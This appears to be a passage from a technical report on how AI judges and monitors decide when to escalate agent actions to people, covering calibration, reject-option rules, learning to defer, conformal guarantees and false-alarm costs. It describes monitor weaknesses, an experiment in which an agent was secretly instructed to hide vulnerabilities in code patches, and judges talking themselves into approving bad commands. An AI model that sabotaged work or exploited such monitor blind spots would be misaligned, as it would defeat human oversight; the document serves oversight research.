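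Studies disagree on whether reasoning improves a model's calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that slow, step-by-step thinking improves it, even in non-reasoning models that were only shown three examples of such thinking in the prompt. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found that larger reasoning budgets made models more overconfident when they assessed expert-labelled statements about climate science.

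In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some whose answers no model could know. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but was slightly worse at high effort (0.121). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

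These models were answering questions rather than judging. Among the judges that Tian and colleagues tested, reasoning did go with better calibration. DeepSeek-V3 was right 50% of the time with a calibration error of 36 points, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, was right 77% of the time with an error of 12 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, V3's average confidence was about 86% and R1's about 89%, so R1 was better calibrated because it was right more often, not because it was less confident.

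Reasoning improves calibration when it leads a model to the right answer, but when it can't, it may only make the model more confident in a wrong one. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the calibration error equals a model's average confidence in its wrong answers. From low to high reasoning, this error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning helps judges most with mathematics and code, so developers should expect calibration to improve most there too, and should check it separately for vague requests.

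### Confident errors

A confident error is a wrong verdict that the judge gives with confidence above the threshold, so it never escalates the case to a human. Li and colleagues counted such errors at a threshold of 90%.

| Judge | Share of its errors made at 90% confidence or above, mixed tasks (RewardBench) | Same share, hard tasks (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-6 | 41% | 25% |
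| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 68% |

GPT-6 is more accurate than JEV on JudgeBench (93% against 79%), and its confidence better separates correct verdicts from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.91 against 0.75). But a larger share of GPT-6's errors would pass the confidence threshold and not be escalated to a human. Gemini 3.1 Pro would escalate fewer than a third of its errors on the hard tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because GPT-6 and Gemini stated their probabilities in text, while JEV computed them directly.

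Confident errors are more common when something misleads the judge, as the useless refusals misled the gold-standard judge. Among JEV's verdicts at 90% confidence or above, 1.5% were wrong when the better answer was also the more elaborately written one, and 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was more elaborate. In another test, three judges looked for false claims in general responses without any reference text. They were right 54% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. JEV's AUROC on this test was 0.50, so no confidence threshold would have helped.

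Even the highest threshold lets some errors through. Of the 2,332 verdicts that JEV gave at 100% confidence, about 50 disagreed with the benchmark labels, though some of those labels were wrong. GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of the errors, since the two judges were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332. Finding such errors requires checking random verdicts against evidence that doesn't come from another model.

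## When to pass a case on: rules, costs and guarantees

Once a judge has a number for its uncertainty, the developer has to choose the threshold at which it hands a case to a person. Requiring 90% confidence may be far too lax for a command that could erase the only copy of a company's accounts, and needlessly strict for one that deletes a temporary file. The right threshold depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do and the burden of asking a person.

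### A rule from three costs

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) derived the classic rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify an input. The same reasoning works for a judge. Let p be the probability that a command is bad, given the information available to the judge. Suppose a missed problem takes up 100 minutes of the programmer's time, a false alarm takes 5 and a question takes 1. Suppose, for now, that the programmer always answers correctly.

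Letting the command run then has an expected cost of 100p, because the loss occurs only if the command is bad. Blocking it has an expected cost of 5(1 − p), and asking costs 1 whatever p is. Asking has a lower expected cost than letting the command run when p is above 1%, and a lower expected cost than blocking it when p is below 80%, so the judge should escalate between those two values. If nobody is available to ask, the judge should block whenever 100p exceeds 5(1 − p), which happens when p is above 5/105, or about 4.8%.

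| Probability that the command is bad | Cost of letting it run | Cost of blocking it | Cost of asking | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 4.98 | 1 | Let it run |
| 4.8% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 1 | Ask |
| 40% | 40 | 3 | 1 | Ask |
| 50% | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Ask |
| 90% | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Block |

In the disk-space case, if 60 out of 100 programmers would want the folder deleted, p is 40% and the judge should ask. If no programmer is available, it should block the command, even though most programmers would want it to run.

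Asking a person saves the most at 4.8%, where running and blocking the command would otherwise be equally good choices. It saves 3.8 there, but only 1.5 at 50%, where the judge is least certain but blocking the command does fairly little harm. So when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, a person does not help most in the least certain cases.

Raising the cost of a question narrows the band from both ends. At a cost of r, the band runs from r/100 to 1 − r/5, and the ends meet at 4.8% when r is about 4.8. Above that cost the judge should never ask, because guessing costs less than asking even in the most evenly balanced case. In general, the band vanishes when a question costs more than MF/(M + F), where M is the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. If both mistakes cost 1, the limit is 1/2, which is why *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes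 the usual cost of abstaining as a number between 0 and 1/2.

The judge doesn't need an exact value of p to follow the rule. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the upper limit is 80%, it makes no difference whether p is 88% or 96%. The lower limit in this example requires much more precision, because the judge has to tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk. About 2% of the JEV verdicts with 100% confidence disagreed with the benchmark labels. If a judge's most confident "allow" verdicts were wrong that often, letting a command run would cost 2 on average, compared with 1 for asking, so the judge could never let a command run without asking.

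The costs also differ between commands. If "old_exports" has a backup, a wrong deletion might cost only 2. At p = 40%, letting the command run then has an expected cost of 0.8, so the judge should not interrupt the programmer, even though it is just as unsure as before. This is another reason to estimate risk and uncertainty separately.

### Limits instead of prices

Few developers could say what a minute of a security officer's time is worth compared with a lost database. They are more likely to know how many cases the officer can read in a day. The bounded-abstention model, which *MOBA* (2019) describes and extends, needs only the costs of the two kinds of mistake and a cap on the share of cases the system may hand over. A developer can also set a target error rate and let the judge decide as many cases as possible within it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) analyses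 this approach alongside the cost-based and bounded-abstention models.

A developer can enforce a cap on escalations by raising the penalty for each one until the queue is short enough. Suppose 1,000 commands include 100 with a 4% risk and 60 with a 50% risk, and the judge is nearly certain about the others. With a penalty of 1, it would escalate all 160. A correct answer from the programmer reduces the expected loss by 4 on each 4% case and by 2.5 on each 50% case, before counting the programmer's time. If the programmer can answer only 100 questions, the judge should therefore send the 4% cases, for a total reduction of 400. If it sent its least certain cases first, it would send all 60 of the 50% cases and 40 of the others, for a reduction of only 310.

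All of this relies on the judge's probabilities. Chow showed that an optimal system's error rate can be calculated from how the share of rejected cases changes with the threshold, so in principle a developer could monitor errors without labelling any cases. But if the judge is overconfident, this calculation will underestimate the error rate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when the estimates contain errors, separate thresholds for each class can do better.

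A more practical method doesn't use the probabilities. The developer takes past cases with known answers, tries many pairs of thresholds on the judge's raw score, and keeps the pair with the lowest total cost. The scores only have to rank the cases roughly correctly. Finding enough bad cases is difficult, and without enough of them, a single missed problem among the past cases can move the lower threshold a long way.

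### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty for passing on any question, but a person is more useful on some questions than on others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proposed "learning to defer", in which a model learns when to hand over a case based partly on how well the person would handle it.

The older approach, rejection learning, trains a model with a fixed penalty for each case it hands over. In learning to defer, Madras and colleagues replaced the fixed penalty with the person's loss on that case. They proved that the two approaches are equivalent if the person has the same loss on every case, so rejection learning is a special case of learning to defer.

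Their example is a model that looks for melanoma but is poor at detecting the non-pigmented kind and has low confidence in those cases. Under rejection learning, it would pass them to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain verdict. The model should also pass on some cases where its confidence is fairly high, if the doctor knows that illness particularly well.

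*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally bad and asking a person has no downside, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is at least as likely to be right as the model. Suppose a judge is 60% sure that a deletion is fine. It should ask the programmer, who knows what is in the folder and would be right 99% of the time, but not a security officer who would be right 55% of the time. If asking has a downside, such as delay, the person's advantage in accuracy has to outweigh it.

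When a judge is too limited to learn everything, it can do better by learning its task and the handover rule together. The more obvious way to apply this rule is to train the judge, separately train a second model to predict when the person is right, and compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail with an example in which the data contain two groups and the expert classifies the larger one perfectly. A simple model trained alone is fitted to both groups and does badly on both. If it learns the handover rule as well, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

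Their training method adds "hand over" to the list of possible answers. For each training case, the developer needs the correct answer and the expert's answer. Training makes the correct answer more likely, and it also makes "hand over" more likely if the expert got that case right. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the highest-scoring option is the one the rule recommends.

A large general-purpose judge has less need to specialise than the small classifiers in these experiments, but it may still lack information that the person has, and extra training won't supply it. A simpler scheme that Madras and colleagues also describe may be enough for such a judge. The developer leaves the judge unchanged and sets two thresholds on its score, choosing the values that make the judge and human most accurate together.

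Either way, the developer needs records of people's decisions together with the correct answers. Claude Code users approved 93% of the prompts, but that rate is little evidence of when they were right. Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decisions and simulated the human in their experiments, so their results are better evidence for the principle than for any estimate of how much a developer would gain.

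The person's accuracy also depends on what the judge shows them. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method so that the system chooses both an expert and what information to give them, with a fee for each. In the disk-space case, the security officer might be a better choice than the judge if given a list of the folder's contents along with the question.

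### How Trust or Escalate sets its thresholds

Minimising expected cost doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. Jung, Brahman and Choi designed *Trust or Escalate* to provide such a guarantee. The user chooses a level of agreement with people, say 90%, and the system finds a confidence threshold above which the judge's verdicts reach that level. The confidence comes from the simulated annotators described in the previous section, but the guarantee would also hold with other confidence measures.

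The procedure for one judge is as follows:

1. Collect people's preferences on a set of cases. Jung and colleagues used about 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold, such as 99.9% confidence, and count how often the verdicts above it disagree with people.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, to allow for luck in the choice of cases.
4. Lower the threshold in small steps, and stop at the last one where the bound is still within the user's limit.

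The bound is the highest true disagreement rate at which a result this good would still have a reasonable chance of occurring. Jung and colleagues set that chance at 10%. If people disagree with 20 of 200 verdicts, the observed rate is 10% but the bound is about 13%, so the threshold would pass a 15% limit but fail a 10% one.

A cascade repeats this for each judge, starting with the cheapest. Each later judge's threshold depends only on the cases that the earlier judges left undecided. Because any judge might pass its test by chance, each one faces a stricter test than it would alone. With three judges, the 10% allowance for bad luck becomes 3.3% each. The disagreement rate of the whole cascade is a weighted average of the individual judges' rates, so if each judge is within the limit, the cascade is too.

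Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of three now-old models, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo, on real conversations between users and chatbots. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people 77.8% of the time. The cascade decided 79.1% of cases and agreed with people on over 80% of those. The two cheaper models made 88.1% of the cascade's decisions.

Simpler ways of setting the threshold did much worse than the cascade. Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different labelled cases and a target of 85% agreement. Accepting every verdict for which GPT-4's confidence was at least 85% met the target in 0.1% of the runs. Choosing the threshold that just met the target on the labelled cases, with no allowance for chance, succeeded in 54.4%. The cascade succeeded in 91.0%, consistent with its 10% allowance for failure, and decided 63.2% of the cases.

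The cascade is cheaper than running GPT-4 with the same procedure on every case, but it isn't always cheaper than a plain GPT-4 verdict. With five simulated annotators, it cost 2.8 times as much as one GPT-4 call per case. With one, it cost about two thirds as much as that call and still decided 60.9% of the cases, so the other four added little coverage for the money.

Jung and colleagues leave the remaining cases undecided. At the 85% target, a developer who wanted people to decide them would need enough staff to review more than a third of all cases.

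### What agreement with people does not cover

The guarantee covers agreement with people, who can be wrong. If the people who labelled the cases prefer a confident falsehood to a hesitant truth, a judge with the same bias can satisfy the guarantee while giving wrong verdicts. For requests with no ground truth, human preference may be the only available standard. But for a file deletion, the developer should use labels that record whether the files turned out to matter.

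New cases also have to resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a moderate change by setting the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applying them to answers from others. The cascade still met its target in more than 90% of runs at every target level they tried. Its coverage fell as the target rose, from 91% of cases at a 75% target to 72% at 80%, 55% at 85% and 32% at 90%.

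None of those chatbots had been trained against the judge, so the test is only weak evidence about a model that has learned to exploit it. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.84 on pairs of answers in similar styles, but 0.76 on pairs where style favoured the worse answer. Thresholds set on the first kind of pair would let through more errors on the second.

Even when the cases resemble each other, the limit applies to the accepted verdicts as a group. Suppose a judge accepts 900 verdicts on ordinary commands, 5% of them wrong, and 100 on long scripts, 55% of them wrong. Its overall error rate is 10%, but a user who mostly runs long scripts will see a rate well above that.

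Like overall accuracy, a single error rate can hide missed problems when bad actions are rare. If 5% of commands are bad, a judge that allows every command meets a 10% error limit with full coverage. The remedy is to test the "allow" verdicts separately and limit the share that are wrong.

To show with 90% confidence that fewer than 1% of the allowed commands are bad, a developer needs 230 labelled allowed commands with no bad ones among them, or 388 with one. If the limit is 0.1%, the developer needs about 2,300 with no bad ones. A developer is unlikely to have enough labelled cases to give this kind of guarantee for rarer failures.

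### Newer guarantees for judges

Several newer methods use conformal techniques, which turn almost any confidence score into a guarantee by checking it against labelled cases. They usually assume that the new and labelled cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined cases is equally likely.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets the confidence threshold using a simple total. With a 10% error limit, each correct verdict the judge accepts adds 0.1 to the total, and each wrong one subtracts 0.9. The system uses the lowest threshold that leaves a total of at least 1, as a margin for the next, unknown case. Ten correct verdicts are enough if there are no errors, and 19 if there is one.

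*SCOPE* requires fewer labelled cases than *Trust or Escalate*, but its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the error rate within the limit on average over all the sets of labelled cases a developer might have drawn, so a developer with an unlucky set could exceed the limit. *Trust or Escalate* aims to keep the error rate within the limit for at least nine developers in ten.

In tests with a 10% limit, the error rate among accepted verdicts averaged 9.7% to 9.9% for every judge and benchmark, but the judges differed in how many cases they could decide.

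| Judge | Coverage on MT-Bench (chatbot conversations) | Coverage on RewardBench | Coverage on Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

If the error limit is fixed, a stronger judge mostly reduces how much work is left for people. On MT-Bench, the smallest judge would leave about 75% of cases to a human, and the largest would leave 46%. A developer can use figures like these to decide whether a stronger judge costs less than the human reviews it replaces.

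A judge can also search for missing facts before it passes a case on. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. Each judge first works from memory. If it isn't confident, it searches the web, reads three results and tries again. If it is still unsure, it gives no verdict and flags the case for human review, although the experiment had no human reviewers.

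With a 20% error limit, an 8-billion-parameter judge could decide 7% of the cases in one set of questions from memory and 82% with the search. The search made the judge less sure in 14% to 29% of cases, which is why the second attempt has its own threshold. With a stricter limit of 5%, the judges could never decide more than 21% of cases and often could decide none.

The strength of the overseen model also mattered. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the best judge could decide 86% of the cases when an 8-billion-parameter model had written the answers, but only 53% when a 70-billion-parameter model had. If this pattern holds for current models, a developer who upgrades the overseen model and keeps the same judge should expect more escalations.

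This guarantee concerns factual correctness instead of human preference, though the labels in the main experiments came from another small model that compared each answer with a reference. The proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but the system searches many pairs of thresholds for the one with the highest coverage, which favours pairs that did well by chance. Badshah and colleagues therefore also report a more conservative version. In practice, the error rate stayed within the limit in every main test, and again on two sets of questions when they repeated the web searches three months later.

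*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) provides a similar guarantee for a judge that defers to human evaluation when it can't choose between two answers. According to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), all earlier guarantees for judges applied only to choosing between two answers. During training, a judge often has to rank eight attempts or score them out of ten, so a guarantee for pairs wouldn't directly cover those tasks.

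### Learning from observed harm

A deployed agent constantly meets new situations, and someone may be trying to mislead it, so its cases are unlikely to be exchangeable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids assuming exchangeability by adjusting the system after each action. The paper's guarantee limits the long-run rate of harmful actions, whatever order the situations come in.

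At each step the agent proposes several actions, one of which is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or deferring. It gives each action a score for usefulness. A group of overseers, which may be much weaker models, also scores each action. The penalty for an action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the fallback. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

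usefulness − λ × penalty,

where λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, it observes whether there was any harm, and updates λ by adding η × (harm − α). Here harm is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, α is the target rate of harm, and η is the step size.

With a target of 5% and a step size of 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one harmful action. If more than one action in 20 were harmful, λ would keep rising until the system always chose the fallback, which would stop the harm.

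The guarantee takes time to become useful. After n actions, the rate of harm is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/n,

where λ₀ is the starting value and λ* is a value high enough to force the fallback everywhere. If λ* is 0.8, the system starts at zero, and the step size is 0.1, the bound after 100 actions is still nine percentage points above the target.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 software problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each, with different amounts of effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to hide a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch ten times, and the least thorough patch was the fallback.

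| Setting | Share of chosen patches with a hidden vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets with overseers weaker than the agent, which suggests that the judge doesn't always have to be stronger. But at the 5% target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than the fallback did, compared with the 17 points it could have gained without oversight. Overman and Bayati prove that the system needs less caution when the overseers' scores separate harmful actions more clearly from the fallback, so better judges should let it keep more of the agent's useful work.

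The method also relies on feedback about when harm has occurred. The experimenters knew which patches contained vulnerabilities, but a company might discover a vulnerability months later or never. Overman and Bayati show that a bounded delay weakens the guarantee only temporarily. But harm that nobody discovers would make the system less cautious, because it would count the harmful actions as harmless.

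The system also becomes more cautious in response to harm that has already happened. A 5% target over 300 patches allows 15 vulnerabilities, and after a long safe period the system becomes more permissive. That might be acceptable for false alarms or easily reversible mistakes, but it would not protect the only copy of the accounts. Overman and Bayati say extremely rare catastrophes need separate monitoring of individual actions.

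### Escalation during training

In training, a judge has to assess far more cases than people could review, so most escalated cases have to go to a stronger model. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a fast reward model with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before giving a verdict. The reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, compares two answers and returns a number for how much better one is than the other.

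Its measure of uncertainty is how unfamiliar the pair of answers is. The reward model turns each pair into a list of numbers, φ, and the uncertainty is

u = √(1 + λφᵀΣφ).

The matrix Σ summarises the training data. The term φᵀΣφ is small if the pair resembles many pairs in that data and large if it doesn't. λ here is a scaling factor. If u is at or below a threshold, the system uses the reward model's number. Otherwise, DeepSeek-R1 decides which answer is better or declares a tie.

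Xu and colleagues chose this measure because a stronger judge can help with an unfamiliar pair but not much with a close one on which people disagree. This is similar to the earlier distinction between doubt about facts and doubt about wishes. Calculating u takes only one run of the reward model, so the system can decide which pairs to escalate without repeated verdicts.

They compared this with sending the same number of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 at random. This matters because any escalation to a better judge should raise accuracy, even if the uncertainty measure is useless. RM-Bench, the harder of their two tests, contains pairs in which style can mislead the judge.

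| Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 (RewardBench / RM-Bench) | RewardBench, by uncertainty | RewardBench, at random | RM-Bench, by uncertainty | RM-Bench, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.9% / 2.0% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 9.2% / 10.7% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 24.1% / 26.7% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 42.5% / 44.1% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
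| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

On RewardBench, sending DeepSeek-R1 42.5% of the pairs, selected by uncertainty, produced 86% of the improvement it could provide, while random selection produced 36%. On RM-Bench, sending 44.1% of the pairs produced 69% of the improvement with selection by uncertainty and 45% with random selection. Uncertainty is therefore a useful but far from precise way to choose which pairs to send. Xu and colleagues report in their poster a correlation of only about −0.2 between uncertainty and accuracy.

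Uncertain pairs also took DeepSeek-R1 longer to judge. On RewardBench, escalating the 42.5% of pairs that were uncertain took 609 seconds, compared with 541 for the same number of random pairs and 1,113 for all pairs. A developer who plans only by the number of escalations would underestimate the time they take.

DeepSeek-R1, the stronger judge, wasn't better at everything. On RewardBench's ordinary chat questions, it scored 95.5% alone and the reward model scored 95.8% alone, but the combination scored 98.3%, so each must have been right on some pairs that the other got wrong. Learning to defer addresses this situation, and a rule that also predicted DeepSeek-R1's mistakes might have done even better.

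Xu and colleagues then used the combined judge to train a chat model. The chat model wrote four answers to each of about 20,000 prompts, and training favoured answers that compared well with the other three. Its score on Arena-Hard was 24.5% before training. It rose to 28.1% with the reward model alone, and to 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a similar share of pairs chosen at random, the score was 28.5%.

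The improvement from escalation is small enough that chance may explain some of it. When DeepSeek-R1 judged a random 6.4% of the pairs, the trained model scored 26.5%, lower than with no escalation. There is no obvious reason a few better verdicts would make training worse, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance. The gains on two other tests were also small, though both tests showed a gain at the highest level of escalation.

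Measuring unfamiliarity could be especially useful in training. As the overseen model's answers drift away from the ones the judge learned from, the system would automatically escalate more of them. That helps only if the stronger judge gives better verdicts on those answers. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, a much larger judge also gave high scores to the useless refusals, so escalating to that judge would have used more compute without correcting the scores.

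Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain pairs to people and adding their verdicts to the reward model's training data. The 18.3% of pairs that went to DeepSeek-R1 were 21,363 comparisons, which would take one person about 356 hours at a minute each. Judging 1% of the pairs would take a more manageable 20 hours or so, and training the reward model on each answer could also improve its verdicts on similar pairs later in training.

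## False alarms against missed problems

If a judge misses too many bad commands, the developer can lower its threshold without any new training or compute, but the judge will then stop more harmless commands. To lower both error rates at once, the developer needs a judge that is better at telling bad commands from harmless ones, which the proposal's extra capability and compute are supposed to provide.

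### One judge, many thresholds

The judge in the report's first example flagged 80% of bad actions and 5% of harmless ones. Suppose it returns a score, so the developer can choose other thresholds. We can then compare it with a better judge. All the figures are invented.

| False positive rate | Recall, original judge | Recall, better judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 55% | 80% |
| 2% | 65% | 87% |
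| 5% | 80% | 93% |
| 15% | 92% | 98% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Plotting recall against the false positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It starts at the bottom left, where the judge flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the judge flags everything. The curve rises steeply at first, because very high scores are much more common among bad actions than among harmless ones, and then flattens as the remaining bad actions get harder to distinguish from harmless ones. Flagging at random would give a straight diagonal line.

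Changing a judge's threshold trades false alarms against missed problems. If the developer cuts the original judge's false positive rate from 5% to 1%, recall drops from 80% to 55%. The better judge can reach 80% recall with a false positive rate of only 1%. It can also reduce both kinds of error relative to the original's starting point, with 87% recall and a 2% false positive rate.

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, measured the trade-off between false alarms and missed fraud. The same system caught 26% of the fraud when it could flag 1% of clean sessions, 44% at both 5% and 10%, and 69% at 20%. A recall figure therefore means little without its false positive rate.

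A developer can't always choose the point they want on the curve. In the same test, many clean sessions had the highest possible risk score, so the only threshold that kept wrongful blocks under 1% would have blocked nothing. Judges that score out of ten can easily have this problem.

Instructions can work like a threshold too. When Trębacz and colleagues told OpenAI's code reviewer to share as many findings as possible, it reported more real bugs and more false ones, and when they asked only for critical bugs it was certain of, it reported fewer of both. GPT-5.1-Codex, with access to the whole project, had higher recall and higher precision than GPT-5, so it was better at telling real bugs from false ones rather than just more cautious.

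In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 responses, half of which contained misbehaviour. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation was −0.54), so some of the models differed in how readily they flagged responses, as well as in ability. A few, including GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast, did fairly well on both measures. On open safety violations, asking monitors to quote evidence for their flags reduced misses but sharply increased false alarms, perhaps because suspicious-looking text is easy to quote.

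Training can improve a judge on one kind of problem and make it worse on another. When Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on safety violations in code, its miss rate on such violations fell from 59% to zero, with a false alarm rate of only 3%. But the trained model missed 86% of the cases where code exploited a loophole in the task.

### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, follows from three numbers. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Out of N actions, πN are bad, and the judge flags rπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are harmless, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags gives

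precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

For the original judge, with a base rate of 10%, this is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is bad. A judge with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 99 of the 100 bad actions and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of its 10,098 alerts are correct, or about one in a hundred, even though it judges 99% of all actions correctly.

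*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses the same figures for a medical test. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease. The result surprises people because they tend to ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Higher recall would barely improve precision. With perfect recall, 100 of 10,099 alerts would be correct, which is still about 1%. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision. For half the alerts to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly the base rate.

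Axelsson's main example was a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even if the detector caught both, a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of alarms would be real. He concluded that false alarms limit how useful a detector can be more than missed intrusions do.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether a case is a single action or a whole task. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a programmer whose agent takes 100 harmless actions during a long task has a 63% chance of getting at least one false alarm.

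Tests of judges usually contain many more bad cases than real use does. *StepShield* (2026) measured a judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate. At the test's base rate of 8.1%, the judge's precision is 60%. If only one case in 10,000 were bad, the same error rates would give a precision of 0.17%, or one correct alert in nearly 600. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) recalculates precision at a base rate of 8%, but that rate comes from the share of users' requests that are malicious, which may be very different from how often agents misbehave.

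Developers can measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, where harmless cases are plentiful, but they need many cases to show that the rate is low. *Agentic Commerce Bench* reports no false alarms in 80 legitimate cases for one check, which shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3.8%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Recall is harder to measure because real bad cases are scarce. OpenAI therefore tests its judge of agents' actions on partly synthetic cases, and its recall figures depend on how closely those cases resemble real ones.

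### Reviewer hours

If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the judge in the example creates 842 hours of work a day. The company would need 105 people reviewing alerts for eight hours a day, and they would spend 8.5 hours for each real problem they found. The next table keeps recall at 99% and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per day | Precision | Reviewer hours per day |
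|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 842 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 92 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 17 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 91% | 9 |

The lower rows require a better judge. If the company raised the threshold on the existing judge to reach a false positive rate of 0.1%, recall might fall to 60%. Reviewers would then spend 88 hours a day finding 60 problems, and the other 40 would get through.

A company is likely to start with the number of reviewers it has. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) argues that review capacity determines the acceptable false positive rate. Two people working eight hours a day can read 192 alerts daily. If 99 of those are real problems, they have time for 93 false alarms, which means a false positive rate just under 0.01%.

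Reviewers may also stop taking alerts seriously. Studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested to Axelsson that most would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false, though there were no experiments on security staff to draw on. Claude Code's users now approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. If a reviewer approves alerts out of habit, the one real problem in a hundred gets through despite the judge's 99% recall.

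### What each part of the proposal should change

With more compute, a judge can clear a false alarm, for example by finding a backup of "old_exports" and letting the deletion run. It can also find a subtler problem, such as a script that matches a folder nobody mentioned. But it can also excuse a bad command, perhaps by arguing that a programmer who wants disk space won't miss some old files. This can look just like clearing a false alarm, because in both cases the judge first suspects the command and then approves it. To tell them apart, the developer has to look at whether the judge checked a fact or only found an argument.

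| Change | Expected effect on false alarms | Expected effect on missed problems |
|---|---|---|
| More capable judge | Fewer, though graders may mistake real findings for false alarms | Fewer, if the judge has the information it needs |
| More compute on every case | Fewer if it checks facts, more if it dwells on remote dangers | Fewer if it finds subtler problems, more if it finds excuses |
| More compute on flagged cases only | Fewer | No fewer, and possibly more |
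| Escalation to a person | Fewer, in exchange for human work | Fewer, but only among cases that reach the person |

Judges that spend extra compute only on flagged cases can confirm or clear those flags, but they can't catch a problem that the first check missed. Anthropic's judge for Claude Code works this way. According to gu-log (2026), its second stage greatly reduced false alarms but let more bad actions through.

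A second check can still save much of the review work. Suppose another judge with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate reads the 10,098 alerts, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. About 98 real problems and 100 false alarms remain. Reviewing them takes 17 hours instead of 842. But if both judges tend to flag the same harmless commands, the second might clear only 60% of the false alarms. About 4,000 would remain, and reviewers would need 341 hours a day.

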